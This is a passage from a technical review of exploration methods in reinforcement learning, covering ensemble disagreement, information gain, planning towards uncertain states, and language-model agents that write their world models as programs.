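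The simplest case is a game in which the learner guesses a hidden number between 0 and 1, and the teacher replies "higher" or "lower". As the game goes on, a growing share of random guesses falls outside the interval where the number could still be and gives no information. After ten random guesses, the interval has an average length of 1/6. Ten midpoint guesses shrink it to 1/1,024. With a committee of two, the learner guesses a random point between the members' numbers and gains about 0.82 bits per guess. With larger committees, the gain approaches one bit.

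Seung and colleagues found the same pattern for a perceptron, a simple classifier that separates two classes with a flat boundary. Its error fell in inverse proportion to the number of random examples, but exponentially with the number of questions chosen by the committee. Over the first examples, though, a committee of two did hardly better than random choice. Freund, Seung and colleagues then proved in *Information, Prediction, and Query by Committee* (1992) that the error falls exponentially whenever a committee of two keeps gaining at least some fixed amount of information per question.

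The analysis by Seung and colleagues assumes that one of the candidate rules is exactly right. Their learner also draws random questions until it finds one that splits the committee, which takes longer as the remaining rules come to agree.

### A robot that experiments on its own body

In 2006, researchers at Cornell University used disagreement to guide a physical robot. The robot had four legs, eight motorised joints and two tilt sensors, but no description of how its parts fitted together. It had to work out its own shape from the way its body tilted when it moved:

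1. Make a random movement and record the tilt.
2. Search for 15 simulated bodies that would have tilted in the same way.
3. Search for the movement on which those simulated bodies predict the most different tilts.
4. Make that movement, add the result to the records, and return to step 2.

After 16 movements, the robot used its most accurate simulated body to work out how to walk. The researchers then removed the lower part of one leg, and the robot ran the procedure again to find out what had changed. For comparison, the researchers ran two versions that moved at random, with the same number of movements and about the same amount of computation.

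| How the robot chose its movements | Runs that found the right body plan | Average error of the model | Error in the damaged leg's length |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random, with all modelling at the end | 7 of 30 | 9.6 cm | 5.6 cm |
| At random, with modelling after each movement | 8 of 30 | 9.7 cm | 4.6 cm |
| By disagreement | 13 of 30 | 7.3 cm | 2.2 cm |

Unlike most later experiments, this one measured the accuracy of the model itself. Chance could explain the gap between 13 and 8 correct body plans, but the gap in estimates of the damaged leg's length is too large to be chance. Disagreement was also a rough sign of the models' accuracy. Across the 30 runs, its rank correlation with error was 0.425, where 1 means that both put the runs in the same order and 0 means that they are unrelated. The robot had an advantage that a neural network lacks, because its candidate models included every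 flat arrangement of its limbs, and therefore the true one.

### Five networks instead of one

*Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement* (Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta, 2019) extended the method to neural networks and images. Its agent trains an ensemble of five networks to predict the features of the next state from the current features and the action. The networks start from different random weights, and each trains on its own bootstrap sample of the stored transitions. The sample is drawn at random with replacement, so each network sees some transitions several times and others not at all.

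The intrinsic reward is the variance of the predictions,

r(s, a) = (1/K) Σ ‖f_k(s, a) − f̄(s, a)‖²,

where K is the number of networks, f_k(s, a) is the prediction of network k, and f̄(s, a) is the average prediction.

In the lever room, let one model follow H1 and the other H2, and record an open door as 1 and a shut door as 0. For C, pulling the lever without the key, the models predict 1 and 0. Their average is 0.5, each lies 0.5 away from it, and the variance is 0.25. For A and D the models make the same prediction, so the variance is zero. It is also zero for B, the screen, because a network that minimises squared error learns the average outcome, so both models predict the average of the 16 patterns. That prediction is wrong every time the agent looks, but both models make the same one. Sekar, Rybkin and colleagues (2020), in *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models*,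 divide by K − 1 instead of K, which would make the score for C 0.5 and leave the order of the actions unchanged.

Pathak and colleagues tested the reward where randomness had defeated prediction error:

- In a test with handwritten digits much like that of Hou and colleagues, disagreement fell almost to zero for both the predictable and the random transitions. Prediction error stayed higher for the random ones.
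- In a maze with a television and a remote control, the disagreement agent reached the goal more reliably than an agent rewarded for prediction error. Without the television the two did about equally well.
- In Atari games that sometimes repeated the previous action instead of the chosen one, disagreement outperformed prediction error. In the ordinary, nearly deterministic games, it was as good or slightly better in most cases.

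They also tried rewarding the variance of the networks' errors, which did much worse. If one network predicts 1, another predicts −1 and the outcome is 0, their errors are the same size even though their predictions conflict.

The last experiment used a real robot arm with three objects on a table. Each action combined one of 224 × 224 positions with one of 32 ways of grasping or pushing, which makes about 1.6 million actions. After 700 interactions, the researchers tested the arm on new objects. It touched one in about 67% of 80 attempts, compared with 17% for random actions and 1% for an agent that sought prediction error.

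That comparison changes both the reward signal and the learning method. Because the disagreement formula needs only the networks and the action, the agent can calculate directly how to adjust its action to increase disagreement. The prediction-error agent had to learn by trial and error which actions earned reward. In simulation, Pathak and colleagues gave the same disagreement reward to both learning methods, and the direct calculation was about ten times faster. So part of the robot's success comes from how it learned, not from the reward signal. The experiments also report touches and scores, but not how accurate the models became.

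*InDRiVE* (2025) uses ensemble variance as the reward when training a simulated driving agent's world model, before the agent has a task. The ensemble learns from the world model's features but cannot change them, so the variance remains a measure of what the ensemble has not yet learned.

### From information gain to variance

Using variance to measure disagreement follows from expected information gain under one assumption. Suppose each network predicts a bell curve over the next state, with its own centre μ_k but the same noise variance σ² for every network, state and action. Take the state to be a single number, and let v(s, a) be the variance of the centres.

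1. The expected information gain is the entropy of the combined prediction minus the average entropy of the separate predictions.
2. Each separate prediction has entropy ½ ln(2πeσ²). This is the same for every action, so it cannot affect which action scores highest.
3. The combined prediction is a mixture of the K curves. Its variance is σ² + v(s, a), the noise plus the spread of the centres.
4. Among all distributions with a given variance, the bell curve has the largest entropy. The entropy of the mixture is therefore at most ½ ln(2πe(σ² + v(s, a))).
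5. Subtracting the entropy in step 2 leaves

EIG(s, a) ≤ ½ ln(1 + v(s, a)/σ²).

If v is small compared with σ², both sides are close to v/(2σ²). With the noise fixed, the action with the largest variance is then the most informative. Sekar and colleagues reach the same conclusion less formally, by arguing that the mixture spreads out as its centres move apart. MacKay showed in 1992 that variance is proportional to information gain in certain settings. *Epistemically-guided forward-backward exploration* (2025) uses that result to justify exploring where an ensemble's estimates of long-run reward differ.

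The approximation weakens when the disagreement is large relative to the noise. For C, v is 0.25. If σ² is 1, the bound is 0.16 bits, which is reasonable for a faint signal in strong noise. If σ² is 0.01, the bound is 2.4 bits, although a test between two hypotheses can't yield more than one bit. The variance itself has no upper limit and depends on the units. If the agent recorded the door's angle as 0 or 90 degrees, the variance would be 2,025, but the agent would still learn one bit from the pull.

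In *Optimistic Active Exploration of Dynamical Systems*, Sukhija, Treven and colleagues (2023) use the bound itself as the score, summed over every number in the state and every step of a plan. The logarithm limits how much any one large disagreement counts. For Gaussian processes, they prove that an agent eventually learns the true dynamics if it plans with this score and is optimistic about what it will find. The proof requires a calibrated model, one for which the true outcome lies within a known multiple of the model's stated uncertainty almost everywhere.

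### When the noise varies from place to place

Suppose the room has two dials, each showing a fixed value plus random noise. The noise variance σ² is 0.25 on one dial and 25 on the other. After n readings of a dial, models trained on bootstrapped samples give estimates of its fixed value with a variance of about σ²/n. After 100 readings per dial, that variance is 0.0025 for the quiet dial and 0.25 for the noisy one. An agent that maximises this variance will choose the noisy dial until the two variances are equal, which takes about 10,000 readings of that dial.

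Information gain divides by the noise variance σ², which cancels, so the next reading of either dial gives about 1/(2n), or 0.005, nats. The variance reward is right if the goal is equally accurate averages everywhere, which is close to the goal of Tarbouriech and colleagues' agent. But it overestimates how much one more transition would teach the agent in noisy places.

Variance can also miss an informative action. Suppose that under one hypothesis a lever leaves a pointer at 0, and under another it moves the pointer to +1 or −1 with equal probability. Both hypotheses predict an average of 0, so the variance between their averages is zero. Yet one pull would show which is true, and its expected information gain is one bit if the two hypotheses start out equally likely.

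Sekar and colleagues maintain that their method still applies when the noise varies, because it then measures what the agent would learn about the average outcome. Park and Levine (2023), in *Predictable MDP Abstraction for Unsupervised Model-Based RL*, are more cautious and call the variance a "simple (though crude)" estimator of information gain. Their derivation ignores the uncertainty that remains after the models have learned from the outcome, and they warn that this step may fail when the noise varies. Caron and colleagues avoid this problem by having each network predict its own noise and using the full formula, which cancels the noise of the two dials and detects the difference between the two pointer hypotheses.

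### How many models are enough?

An ensemble is a small sample of the models that fit the data, so it can miss a hypothesis that the data still allow. If each model in the lever room had an equal chance of learning H1 or H2, two models would agree half the time and five would all agree one time in 16. When they all agree, the score for C is zero, even though the agent has no evidence about C. If each model had only a one-in-ten chance of learning H2, all five would learn H1 in 59% of cases. A committee that draws new members after every answer has another chance to include the missing hypothesis, but an ensemble that keeps training the same five networks may not.

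Even when the models' predictions differ, the estimate of their variance is uncertain. If the predictions follow a bell curve, an estimate from five models is typically off by about 70%, and one from 50 models by about 20%.

Adding models to an ensemble does not help much if they are too alike. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (2026) examines the ensemble in a published world model for robots, whose members share most of their layers. Training fully independent networks reduced the ensemble's overconfidence by a factor of 2.03, but at 100 steps ahead, the real errors were still 5.2 times as large as the disagreement implied. Only 15% of outcomes fell inside a range that should have held 68%. A separate correction factor for each prediction length repaired the published model's estimates, but it worked in only 17 of 36 cases for a model that had never seen the test episodes.

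If an agent uses disagreement only to decide which action to try next, the scale of the disagreement can be wrong as long as it ranks the actions correctly. The scale matters once the agent weighs disagreement against a task reward or divides it by the noise to get information gain.

### Agreement without accuracy

Disagreement does not always rank prediction errors correctly either. *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026) tests five predictors that share one image encoder. When the actions came from the kind of policy that had produced the training data, disagreement ranked the errors well, with a correlation of 0.678. Under random actions, the correlation was only 0.027. This is a problem for exploration, which deliberately takes an agent away from its training data. Combining disagreement with a score for how close an input is to the training data ranked the errors better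 than disagreement alone.

A second difficulty is that disagreement can miss errors when an agent uses its model to imagine many steps ahead. In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) studied a common type of world model that compresses images into a short internal description and predicts how that description changes. They started imagined sequences of 50 steps from unfamiliar states in four simulated control tasks. Disagreement among five predictors began high but soon fell to the level of familiar states, while the imagined body positions drifted further from the true ones. Berger and colleagues explain that the imagined sequences are pulled towards familiar descriptions. Once a sequence looks like the training data, the predictors agree about it, even though it no longer matches what would happen in the environment.

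Khan and Šiljak (2026) ran the most detailed test in *Nothing to Disagree About*. Their simulated robot pushes a T-shaped block, and three networks predict the next image features from the last three images. They changed the world partway through each run and compared the results with those of an otherwise identical run without the change. The table shows how many times larger each quantity became.

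| Change | Error in the block's position | Prediction error in the features | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| The floor becomes slippery | 2.79 | 2.08 | 0.77 |
| The pusher begins to grip the block | 1.45 | 1.30 | 1.07 |

On the slippery floor, the networks' predictions became much worse, but the networks agreed more. An alarm based on disagreement went off in 2% of those runs, compared with 5% of runs where nothing had changed. A change in the lighting, which had no effect on the physics, raised disagreement by 13%, more than any physical change did.

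Khan and Šiljak traced the failure to the networks not using the movement shown in their input images. They replaced the two earlier images with copies of the current one, which removes all sign of movement. The error hardly changed, even on the slippery floor, where the block keeps sliding after the push and its movement is needed for the prediction. The images do contain the information, since a small classifier could often distinguish a slippery floor from a normal one. But on the training floor the block moved only while the robot pushed it, so the networks could learn to predict its motion without tracking its speed. None of them used this evidence, so Khan and Šiljak do not expect a more varied ensemble to help.

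The three networks had about 5% of the training steps of the published model they imitate, and the study covers one task. But the fully trained published model also ignored the block's movement. The three networks did not learn during the test, whereas an exploring agent's would. Khan and Šiljak say that training on floors with different friction would very likely fix this case but would not help with the next property that stays constant in the training data.

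More data of the right kind does not always make models more accurate. The usual argument is that disagreement between models shrinks as they train on more data. *Curious Exploration via Structured World Models Yields Zero-Shot Object Manipulation* (2022) adds the condition that the networks have enough capacity. Networks with too little capacity can settle on the same wrong average, and so can models whose description of the state leaves out something that affects the outcome, such as a key.

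Under the conditions it was trained on, the ensemble's disagreement did give useful warning of its errors. For predictions one step ahead, the rank correlation between disagreement and error in the block's position was 0.56. It fell to 0.22 at 15 steps ahead, although the disagreement itself kept growing with the number of steps, unlike in Berger and colleagues' models.

Khan and Šiljak recommend relying on measured quantities, such as the prediction error, which doubled on the slippery floor. The noisy-television problem prevents an exploring agent from simply switching to prediction error, but the agent could compare the error with the level it has come to expect, as in Hou and colleagues' method.

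## How can an agent head for informative transitions it has not yet met?

Disagreement depends only on predictions, so an agent can compute it for states it has imagined but not visited. With a bonus for novelty or prediction error, the agent has to come across a transition by chance before it can score it and learn to return to it. An agent with a dynamics model can instead look ahead for places where its predictions are likely to fail and plan a route to them. The novelty or uncertainty it computes for these imagined states is called anticipated novelty.

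### Learning to return to places that are no longer new

A reinforcement learning algorithm raises the value of actions that led to a reward. If the reward was a novelty bonus, the agent learns to return to the transition that earned it, but by then its model has trained on that transition and has little left to learn from it. In *Enter the Void*, Sundar, Luo and Wang (2025) argue that this happens because such algorithms treat the reward for a state as fixed, whereas a novelty bonus is meant to shrink with every visit.

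Suppose a room earns a bonus of 1 on the first visit and nothing afterwards. The agent's stored value for the room starts at 1 and moves a tenth of the way towards the latest bonus on each later visit. The value takes seven more visits to fall below one half, and 22 to fall below one tenth. Shyam, Jaśkowski and Gomez (2018) call this over-commitment in *Model-Based Active Exploration*.

Planning avoids the wasted trips. In the lever room, an agent holding the key can put it down because it predicts that pulling the lever afterwards will be informative, even though it has never tried that pull. An agent that rewards itself only for transitions it has already met would put the key down by accident, if at all.

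### Model-Based Active Exploration

Shyam and colleagues built one of the first systems to do this with neural networks, and named it MAX. It turns exploration into an ordinary planning problem inside an imagined environment:

1. Train several networks to predict the next state, each on a different subset of the stored transitions.
2. Set up an imagined environment with the same states and actions as the real one, starting from the agent's current state. The reward for an action is the networks' disagreement about its result, which equals the expected information gain if the networks stand for the hypotheses.
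3. At every imagined step, pick one of the networks at random to supply the next state.
4. Find a policy that collects as much of this reward as possible.
5. Act on that policy in the real environment, store the new transition, retrain the networks and start again.

Because of step 3, the imagined runs visit each possible destination when the networks disagree about where an action leads. In practice, Shyam and colleagues retrained the networks and the policy at fixed intervals to save computation.

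Shyam and colleagues first tested MAX on a chain of 50 states in which the agent can move left or right. The two actions are swapped in about half the states, so a rule such as "always go right" does not work. MAX tried every transition in around 15 episodes. An agent with a count-based bonus and an agent with an ensemble of value estimates had each tried about 40% of them after 60 episodes. When the researchers made one end of the chain random, MAX took longer but still tried every transition.

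A second test put a simulated four-legged robot in a U-shaped maze. MAX reached the far end in 40 episodes, or 12,000 steps, by which time agents without planning were about halfway. One of these agents used the same disagreement reward as MAX but learned only from transitions it had experienced. Comparing it with MAX is the most useful comparison because only the planning differs.

No agent could use its finished model to plan a route through the maze, which Shyam and colleagues attribute partly to errors that build up over long plans. MAX also sometimes planned to move back and forth between two uncertain states, repeating the same lessons, a problem that Joseph and colleagues later corrected.

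MAX was also slow, since it had to keep training new exploration policies. *Receding Horizon Curiosity* (2019) instead searches directly for the most informative sequence of actions. Its model is a small Bayesian network, in which the agent can calculate information gain from a formula.

### Plan2Explore

MAX worked on short lists of numbers such as joint angles. In 2020 Sekar and colleagues extended the approach to images with a system called Plan2Explore. It borrows its world model and its learning method from Dreamer, an agent that trains its policy on imagined experience. After a few random episodes it repeats these steps:

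1. *Train the latent model.* An encoder turns each image of 64 by 64 pixels into a list of features. A recurrent network, which carries a memory from step to step, combines the features with what came before into a compact state. The model learns to predict the next compact state from the current one and the action, before it receives the next image.
2. *Train the ensemble.* Five small networks learn to predict the features of the next image from the compact state and the action. The variance of their predictions is the exploration reward.
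3. *Train the exploration policy in imagination.* Starting from compact states of stored experience, the agent runs its model forward under the current policy and adjusts the policy to meet more disagreement. A further network estimates how much disagreement lies beyond the end of each imagined sequence.
4. *Act.* The agent follows the policy in the real environment and adds the new transitions to its data.

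The agent can imagine thousands of sequences in parallel because it never has to generate their images. The five networks also take far less computation than five complete world models would.

The agent receives a task, in the form of a reward function, only after exploration. It uses this function to label the stored transitions with rewards and trains a network to predict those rewards from compact states. It then trains a new policy inside the same world model without further contact with the environment, though it can collect a few more episodes to improve the policy.

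Sekar and colleagues tested the system on 20 simulated control tasks, where the best possible score is about 1,000. Each agent explored for 3.5 million steps without reward, except Dreamer, which received the task's reward throughout. The table gives each method's average score over the eight tasks with reported results for all methods.

| Method | Average score on eight tasks |
|---|---|
| Dreamer, trained on the task | 702 |
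| Plan2Explore | 637 |
| Prediction error | 442 |
| Disagreement without long-range planning | 227 |
| Random actions | 218 |
| MAX, adapted to images | 172 |

The fourth row is the strongest evidence for anticipation. The agent in that row used the same disagreement reward but could look only one step beyond its stored experience, and it did hardly better than an agent acting at random. The MAX figure is weaker evidence because Sekar and colleagues had to adapt the method, which was designed for low-dimensional states.

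Over all 20 tasks, the gap is wider, with Plan2Explore scoring 564 and Dreamer 695. Plan2Explore beat Dreamer at making a one-legged robot hop, 433 to 337, but scored only 183 to Dreamer's 921 on a four-legged walking task. Random actions did better than Plan2Explore on all three tasks in which a robot finger turns an object. Sekar and colleagues' claim that Plan2Explore "almost matches" the task-trained agent is therefore fair for some tasks but overstates its performance on others.

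A shorter exploration phase narrowed the gap. After a million steps without reward and 150,000 with it, Plan2Explore averaged 644 on the eight tasks, compared with 700 for a Dreamer agent that received reward for all 1.15 million steps.

Sekar and colleagues also tested each model on tasks it had not been trained for. They took a Dreamer agent that had collected its data while learning to make a simulated cheetah run forward, and used its model for running backward and for flipping in either direction. The agent did about as badly as one with random data. Plan2Explore's model supported all four behaviours. These tests measured task scores, not model accuracy.

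### What followed

Later systems kept the ensemble but changed what it predicts. *Curious Exploration via Structured World Models Yields Zero-Shot Object Manipulation* gave the agent a model of separate objects, and the agent handled several objects at once in tasks it had not practised. The agent measured how far the networks' whole predicted trajectories spread apart. Sukhija and colleagues object that noise or instability can also make trajectories diverge, so the agent would keep treating a pencil balanced on its point as informative. DreamerV3-XP (2025) rewards disagreement about the task reward.

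*EpicWorldModel* (Feng, Ost and colleagues, 2026) replaces the ensemble with one model that can generate many different futures. Suppose a robot is looking for a fridge that is out of view. A model that predicts a single future puts the fridge wherever it usually stood in the training data. Samples from the new model put it in several places, and the planner favours going to look when the samples disagree. This raised success rates by up to 22% over an earlier model that predicts a single future. The spread reflects both randomness and ignorance, though, and by finding the fridge the robot learns the current state of the kitchen rather than how kitchens work.

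### Optimism about uncertain dynamics

Planning towards unknown places raises a question that MAX answered by picking a network at random. If the model is unsure where an action leads, which outcome should the plan assume? Many systems use the average prediction. Sukhija and colleagues instead let the planner choose whichever plausible outcome would lead to the most information. Their algorithm, OPAX, adds up the logarithmic score from the previous section over all the steps of a plan, and it imagines each next state as

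s′ = μ(s, a) + β · σ(s, a) · η + noise.

Here μ is the model's average prediction, σ is its epistemic uncertainty, and β is how many σ the agent allows on either side of μ. The planner picks both the action and η, which contains a number between −1 and 1 for each dimension of the state.

Suppose a robot throws a ball. The model predicts that it will land 2 metres away, with σ = 0.5 and β = 2, so any distance from 1 to 3 metres is plausible. The robot has no data about how balls bounce on the carpet, which starts at 2.8 metres. A planner that uses the average never expects to reach the carpet. The optimistic planner sets η to 0.8, which puts the imagined landing at 2.8 metres, and counts the information the robot would gain there. If the real throw reaches the carpet, the robot learns how the ball bounces. If it falls short, the robot has a new measurement of its throw, which narrows the plausible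 range and makes a landing at 2.8 metres less plausible next time.

This is also how the proof works. The difference between the imagined plan and the real one depends on β · σ, so optimism costs less and less as the uncertainty shrinks. For Gaussian processes, Sukhija and colleagues prove that after N episodes of T steps, the largest uncertainty (measured as a variance) that any permitted policy could expect to run into is at most on the order of

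β · T^(3/2) · √(γ / N),

where γ is the most that N episodes could teach about a function of this kind. For common smooth functions, γ grows only like a power of log N, so the whole expression goes to zero. If β and γ stayed fixed, a hundred times as many episodes would cut the bound to a tenth.

The guarantee has conditions:

- The true dynamics must belong to the family of smooth functions that the Gaussian process describes, and must not be too complex within it. This ensures that the model is calibrated.
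- The noise must be Gaussian, independent from step to step and equally large everywhere. With other well-behaved noise a version of the result survives, but β appears to the power T, so the bound can grow exponentially with the length of an episode.
- The planner must find the best plan, which practical planners only approximate.
- The result covers only those states and actions that the agent can reach within an episode.

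The experiments support planning for information much more strongly than they support doing so optimistically. Optimism made less difference than the theory might suggest. On a pendulum, every method that planned for information reduced uncertainty faster than random actions. The optimistic planner had no clear lead over planners that used the average or sampled from the models when the models were Gaussian processes, and it was slightly ahead with ensembles. On later tasks the optimistic planner always performed well, and on a robot arm with four blocks, whose state has 58 numbers, it was at least on par with the best alternative. An agent trained on one task kept up on that task but fell well behind on new ones.

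### Planning at the moment of action

Plan2Explore stores its plans in a policy, which can lag behind the changing model. Sundar and colleagues instead plan with the current model every time the agent has to act. Their planner, which they add to Dreamer, simulates 256 sequences of about 15 steps from the present state, all proposed by Dreamer's policy. It scores each sequence by the predicted reward plus the entropy of the model's predictions, and the agent begins to carry out the best one.

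Once training had levelled off, the agent finished simulated mazes with a new layout each time about 50% faster than plain Dreamer. In the hardest mazes, which had only one path to the goals, it was 20% faster. Its average score in Crafter, a survival game, was about 20% higher, and it did better on three of six robot control tasks. Plan2Explore did worse than Sundar and colleagues' planner in most of these tests but clearly better on one, swinging up a two-link arm.

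But the planner's signal is weaker than disagreement. Like prediction error, it has the noisy-television problem, and Sundar and colleagues rely on the predicted reward to draw the agent away from the noise. They also describe the opposite failure. If only a rare action produces a certain outcome in a state, a model that has seen only the common outcomes makes confident, low-entropy predictions there, so the agent does not seek the rare one.

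Nuijten and de Vries (2026), in *Planning with Expected Free Energy in Learned World Models*, use information gain itself to plan at every step. Only the last layer of their networks is Bayesian, so they can calculate the gain exactly for that layer but ignore uncertainty about the rest. They tested the agent on four control problems in which reward comes only near the goal. By its tenth episode, it kept a pendulum upright for 75% of the steps and a pole on a cart upright for 89%, more than any of the four rival methods. Without the information terms, the same agent failed to reach the goal in that episode on three of the four problems, although a random policy reached it. A planner that uses only reward has no basis for preferring one action over another until it has found the goal once.

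### Novelty scored on predicted frames

An agent can also ask whether a predicted state would be new, whatever the model's uncertainty about it. The difficulty is that a bad model predicts nonsense, and nonsense looks new. Onoda, Kawano and colleagues (2026), in *How Many Exposures Does a World Model Need?*, deal with this in the games of ARC-AGI-3. Their model, WARC, is a neural network that trains on recordings of some games and then plays others, updating its weights after every transition. They added it to a simplified version of Rudakov and colleagues' graph player, which picks among untried actions at random. With WARC, the player ranks those actions:

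1. Predict the next picture for every untried action, or for a random 256 of them if there are more.
2. Measure how far each predicted picture lies from the most similar picture already seen in the level. The distance compares the colours in each block of 4 by 4 cells, after masking anything that changes whatever the player does, such as a timer.
3. Subtract the model's usual error, which is the median distance between predicted and real pictures over the last 20 transitions. Anything below zero counts as zero.
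4. For the 32 best actions, predict a second step, subtract twice the usual error and halve the result.
5. Score each action by the larger of its two numbers. Take the best action, or one time in five a random one.

Suppose the usual error is 3. The model predicts that action X leads to a picture at distance 10 from anything seen, so X scores 10 − 3 = 7. Action Y leads to a picture at distance 2, which scores 0 because a difference that small could easily be a prediction error. A second step from there reaches distance 14, which gives 14 − 6 = 8, halved to 4, so Y scores 4. The player chooses X, but would prefer Y to an action that leads nowhere new. If the usual error were 15, both would score 0 and the player would choose at random, as it did before it had a model.

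Each version of the player had 1,000 actions per game in 20 public games. The efficiency score, RHAE, ranges from 0 to 100.

| Player | Runs that cleared level 1 | Efficiency score |
|---|---|---|
| Graph player alone | 30% | 0.17 |
| With WARC, no learning during play | 32% | 0.21 |
| With WARC, learning during play | 46% | 0.52 |
| With a perfect model | 61% | 1.44 |

Most of the gain came from learning during play. When both versions cleared the first level, the learning version needed a median of 60 actions and the non-learning version 293. The improvement was concentrated in five games, and in 13 the two versions cleared the first level equally often. All these scores are far below those of the best language models. Even with a perfect model, the agent cleared no levels in four games, so better predictions alone would not be enough. When Onoda and colleagues removed the second step of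 lookahead, the results hardly changed, but with so few games they could have detected only a large effect.

The score rewards new pictures, so it shares the weakness of other bonuses for new states. In the lever room, the decisive pull scores zero if the model predicts that the door will stay shut.

### Planning through a model with gaps

All these methods plan with the model whose mistakes they are meant to find. Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Perceiving the Knowledge Boundary*, describe how this can become a vicious cycle in which a false prediction sends the agent to the wrong place, the data it collects there are of little use, and the model stays poor. Errors also compound within a plan. *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (2026) explains that a mistake in encoding an image passes into the predicted state and grows through the predictions that follow.

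Short horizons are the simplest protection against model errors. If a model gets each step right 95% of the time, and one mistake spoils the rest of the plan, then 77% of five-step plans stay accurate to the end, compared with 46% of 15-step plans and 8% of 50-step plans. Starting the imagined sequence in a state the agent has visited, as Plan2Explore does, also helps. Onoda and colleagues' player takes this approach furthest. It follows recorded paths, which are reliable because the games are deterministic, and uses the model only for the last step or two. However, an agent can't find distant gaps in its model with short plans alone, so it also needs a map or a learned estimate of what lies beyond the horizon.

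Frequent replanning limits the harm a bad plan can do. The agent in *Active Exploration for Robotic Manipulation* (2022) plans 20 steps ahead, carries out the first action and then plans again from the state it actually reached. A wrong prediction about step 12 may affect the choice of the first action, but the agent replans before taking each later one.

Sundar and colleagues' agent did worse when it replanned at every step, because it kept abandoning one plan for another. When they trained a small network to decide when to replan, the agent's plans averaged two or three steps. Nuijten and de Vries's agent replans at every step without apparent harm, so the best rate probably depends on how steady the planner's choices are from one step to the next.

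Liu and colleagues filter the sequences an agent imagines. Disagreement among five predictors serves as an exploration bonus and also identifies suspect sequences. The agent keeps a running average of disagreement at each depth of imagination and flags any step that exceeds it by more than two standard deviations. If at least a quarter of a sequence's steps are flagged, the agent excludes the sequence from policy training. Comparing steps at the same depth matters because disagreement rose with depth in all four benchmarks, so a single threshold would penalize every long sequence.

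On a simulated motorway, the agent scored 476, while DreamerV3, the version of Dreamer it was built on, scored 375. The bonus and the filter each helped on their own. But the filter can catch only errors that the predictors disagree about, so it would miss the errors in Berger and colleagues' imagined sequences.

*PlayWorld* (2026) also warns that, on a physical robot, a reward computed from a constantly changing model can be unstable while the robot is moving, and that it complicates monitoring and safety. Its robot instead collects a wide range of behaviour without using the model's uncertainty.

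If a model wrongly predicts that something interesting lies behind a wall, the agent walks into the wall, and the failed prediction is the kind of transition it needs. WARC makes this mistake. Once it has learned how an object moves, it often predicts that the object will pass through the first obstacle it meets, and it improves after a few collisions. But if a model wrongly predicts that nothing interesting will happen somewhere, the agent won't plan to go there, whatever its horizon or replanning schedule. Suppose the agent has opened the door a thousand times, always with the key in hand. Its networks may all have learned to ignore the key, as Khan and Šiljak's ignored the block's movement, and then they all predict that the lever works without it. The agent will test that prediction only by accident, through a bonus for untried actions, or with some check that does not rely on its forward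 model.

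## How does an agent explore when its model is a program or a written theory?

Suppose the agent in the lever room has pulled the lever a thousand times with the key in hand, and its model is a program instead of a set of networks. The program contains the rule "if the agent pulls the lever, the door opens", which is wrong if the lever needs the key.

The agent usually keeps only one program at a time, and the program returns one next state for each action, so the agent has no spread of predictions to measure. Even *OPINE-World*, which can hold several candidate rules in written form, turns them into a single executable program. But any wrong prediction is a counterexample, which the agent can recognise without a threshold or an estimate of noise. The agent can also run every revision on all its stored transitions to see what the change broke. Lehmann and colleagues' agent did this with 38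 transitions before it planned a 13-action route through a level.

Counterexamples make the program easier to revise, but the agent still has to find them, and it cannot tell from the program which untried action will produce one.

### WorldCoder

Tang, Key and Ellis (2024), in *WorldCoder, a Model-Based LLM Agent*, describe an agent that uses a language model, GPT-4, to write its dynamics model in Python. Each state is a list of objects with names, positions and properties, such as whether a door is locked. One function returns the next state and another returns the reward. The method assumes a deterministic environment. It works as follows:

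1. Act until there are at least ten stored transitions.
2. Show the language model a random sample of them and ask for a program.
3. Run the program on every stored transition. Send the ones it gets wrong back to the language model, ask for a correction, and repeat until the program reproduces them all.
4. Plan with the program and carry out the plan, except for one step in 20, which is random.
5. If a new transition contradicts the program, go back to step 3.

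The program must fit the data and also allow some plan that reaches the goal with a positive reward, and this second condition makes the agent explore. When several programs fit, the agent prefers an optimistic one and tests it by trying the plan. Tang and colleagues give the example of an agent that must open a door with a key but has never found the key. It might choose a program that rewards touching the key. That program is wrong, but trying its plan takes the agent to the key.

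They prove a limit on how long this can go on. If the true dynamics and reward are among the programs the agent can write, and its planner is optimal, the agent reaches the goal within

D × (K + 1)

actions. D is the largest number of steps needed to get from any state to any other. K is the size of the largest set of transitions in which each one is independent of the rest, meaning that some candidate program explains all the others but not that one. Each failed plan takes at most D actions and produces a new independent counterexample. After at most K of these, the next plan must succeed.

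For example, suppose a room has three levers, each of which either works or doesn't, and the agent already knows the reward. Pulling one lever gives no information about the others, so K is 3. If no two states are more than 20 steps apart, the agent needs at most 80 actions. The bound is smaller if every candidate program treats the levers alike, because one pull then shows whether all three work.

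The guarantee covers reaching the goal, but not learning the dynamics. If there is a prize behind the door in the lever room, the agent can satisfy both conditions with the program that ignores the key. Once it fetches the key and collects the prize, only the random steps could lead it to pull the lever without the key.

In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, WorldCoder built a working program from its first 50 actions, while reinforcement learning with neural networks needed over a million steps to learn levels with two boxes. The optimistic condition hardly mattered there, because random play already earned rewards. But in a set of simulated household tasks, the agent scored nothing without the condition and typically needed about 20 exploratory steps with it.

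Much of this speed probably came from GPT-4's knowledge of Sokoban, as Tang and colleagues acknowledge. To test this, they added a pair of teleporters that stop working when a box blocks them, and the agent learned that rule too. But the rest of the game was still consistent with GPT-4's prior knowledge.

### A game with misleading names

Alice, the system of Seo and colleagues, has to learn a version of the puzzle game Baba Is You in which the words no longer help. The game's rules are written in blocks of text on the grid. When three blocks line up as WALL IS STOP, walls block movement, and if the player pushes one of those blocks out of line, walls no longer block movement. The same action can therefore have different results depending on which sentences are complete, so the model has to predict the effects of rules that the player can rewrite.

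A language model can guess a lot from words such as STOP, PUSH and WIN, so the researchers made a second version, Baba in Wonderland, which works the same way but renames the twelve property words. PUSH becomes GROW, STOP becomes EAT, and YOU, which marks the object the player controls, becomes STRANGE. The agent gets no dictionary, no description of the rules and no reward.

The renaming does not remove all prior knowledge. Nouns such as BABA and ROCK keep their names, so a language model could recognise the game and would then only have to work out which new word plays which familiar role. One example the researchers discuss fits this reading, since two rival systems wrote generic code for pushing objects but failed to connect it with the word GROW.

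### What a rejected revision reveals

Let E(P; D) be the set of transitions in the data D that program P explains. When a new transition τ contradicts the current program P, Alice asks a language model for a revision Q, which must explain τ as well as everything that P explained:

E(P; D) ∪ {τ} ⊆ E(Q; D ∪ {τ}).

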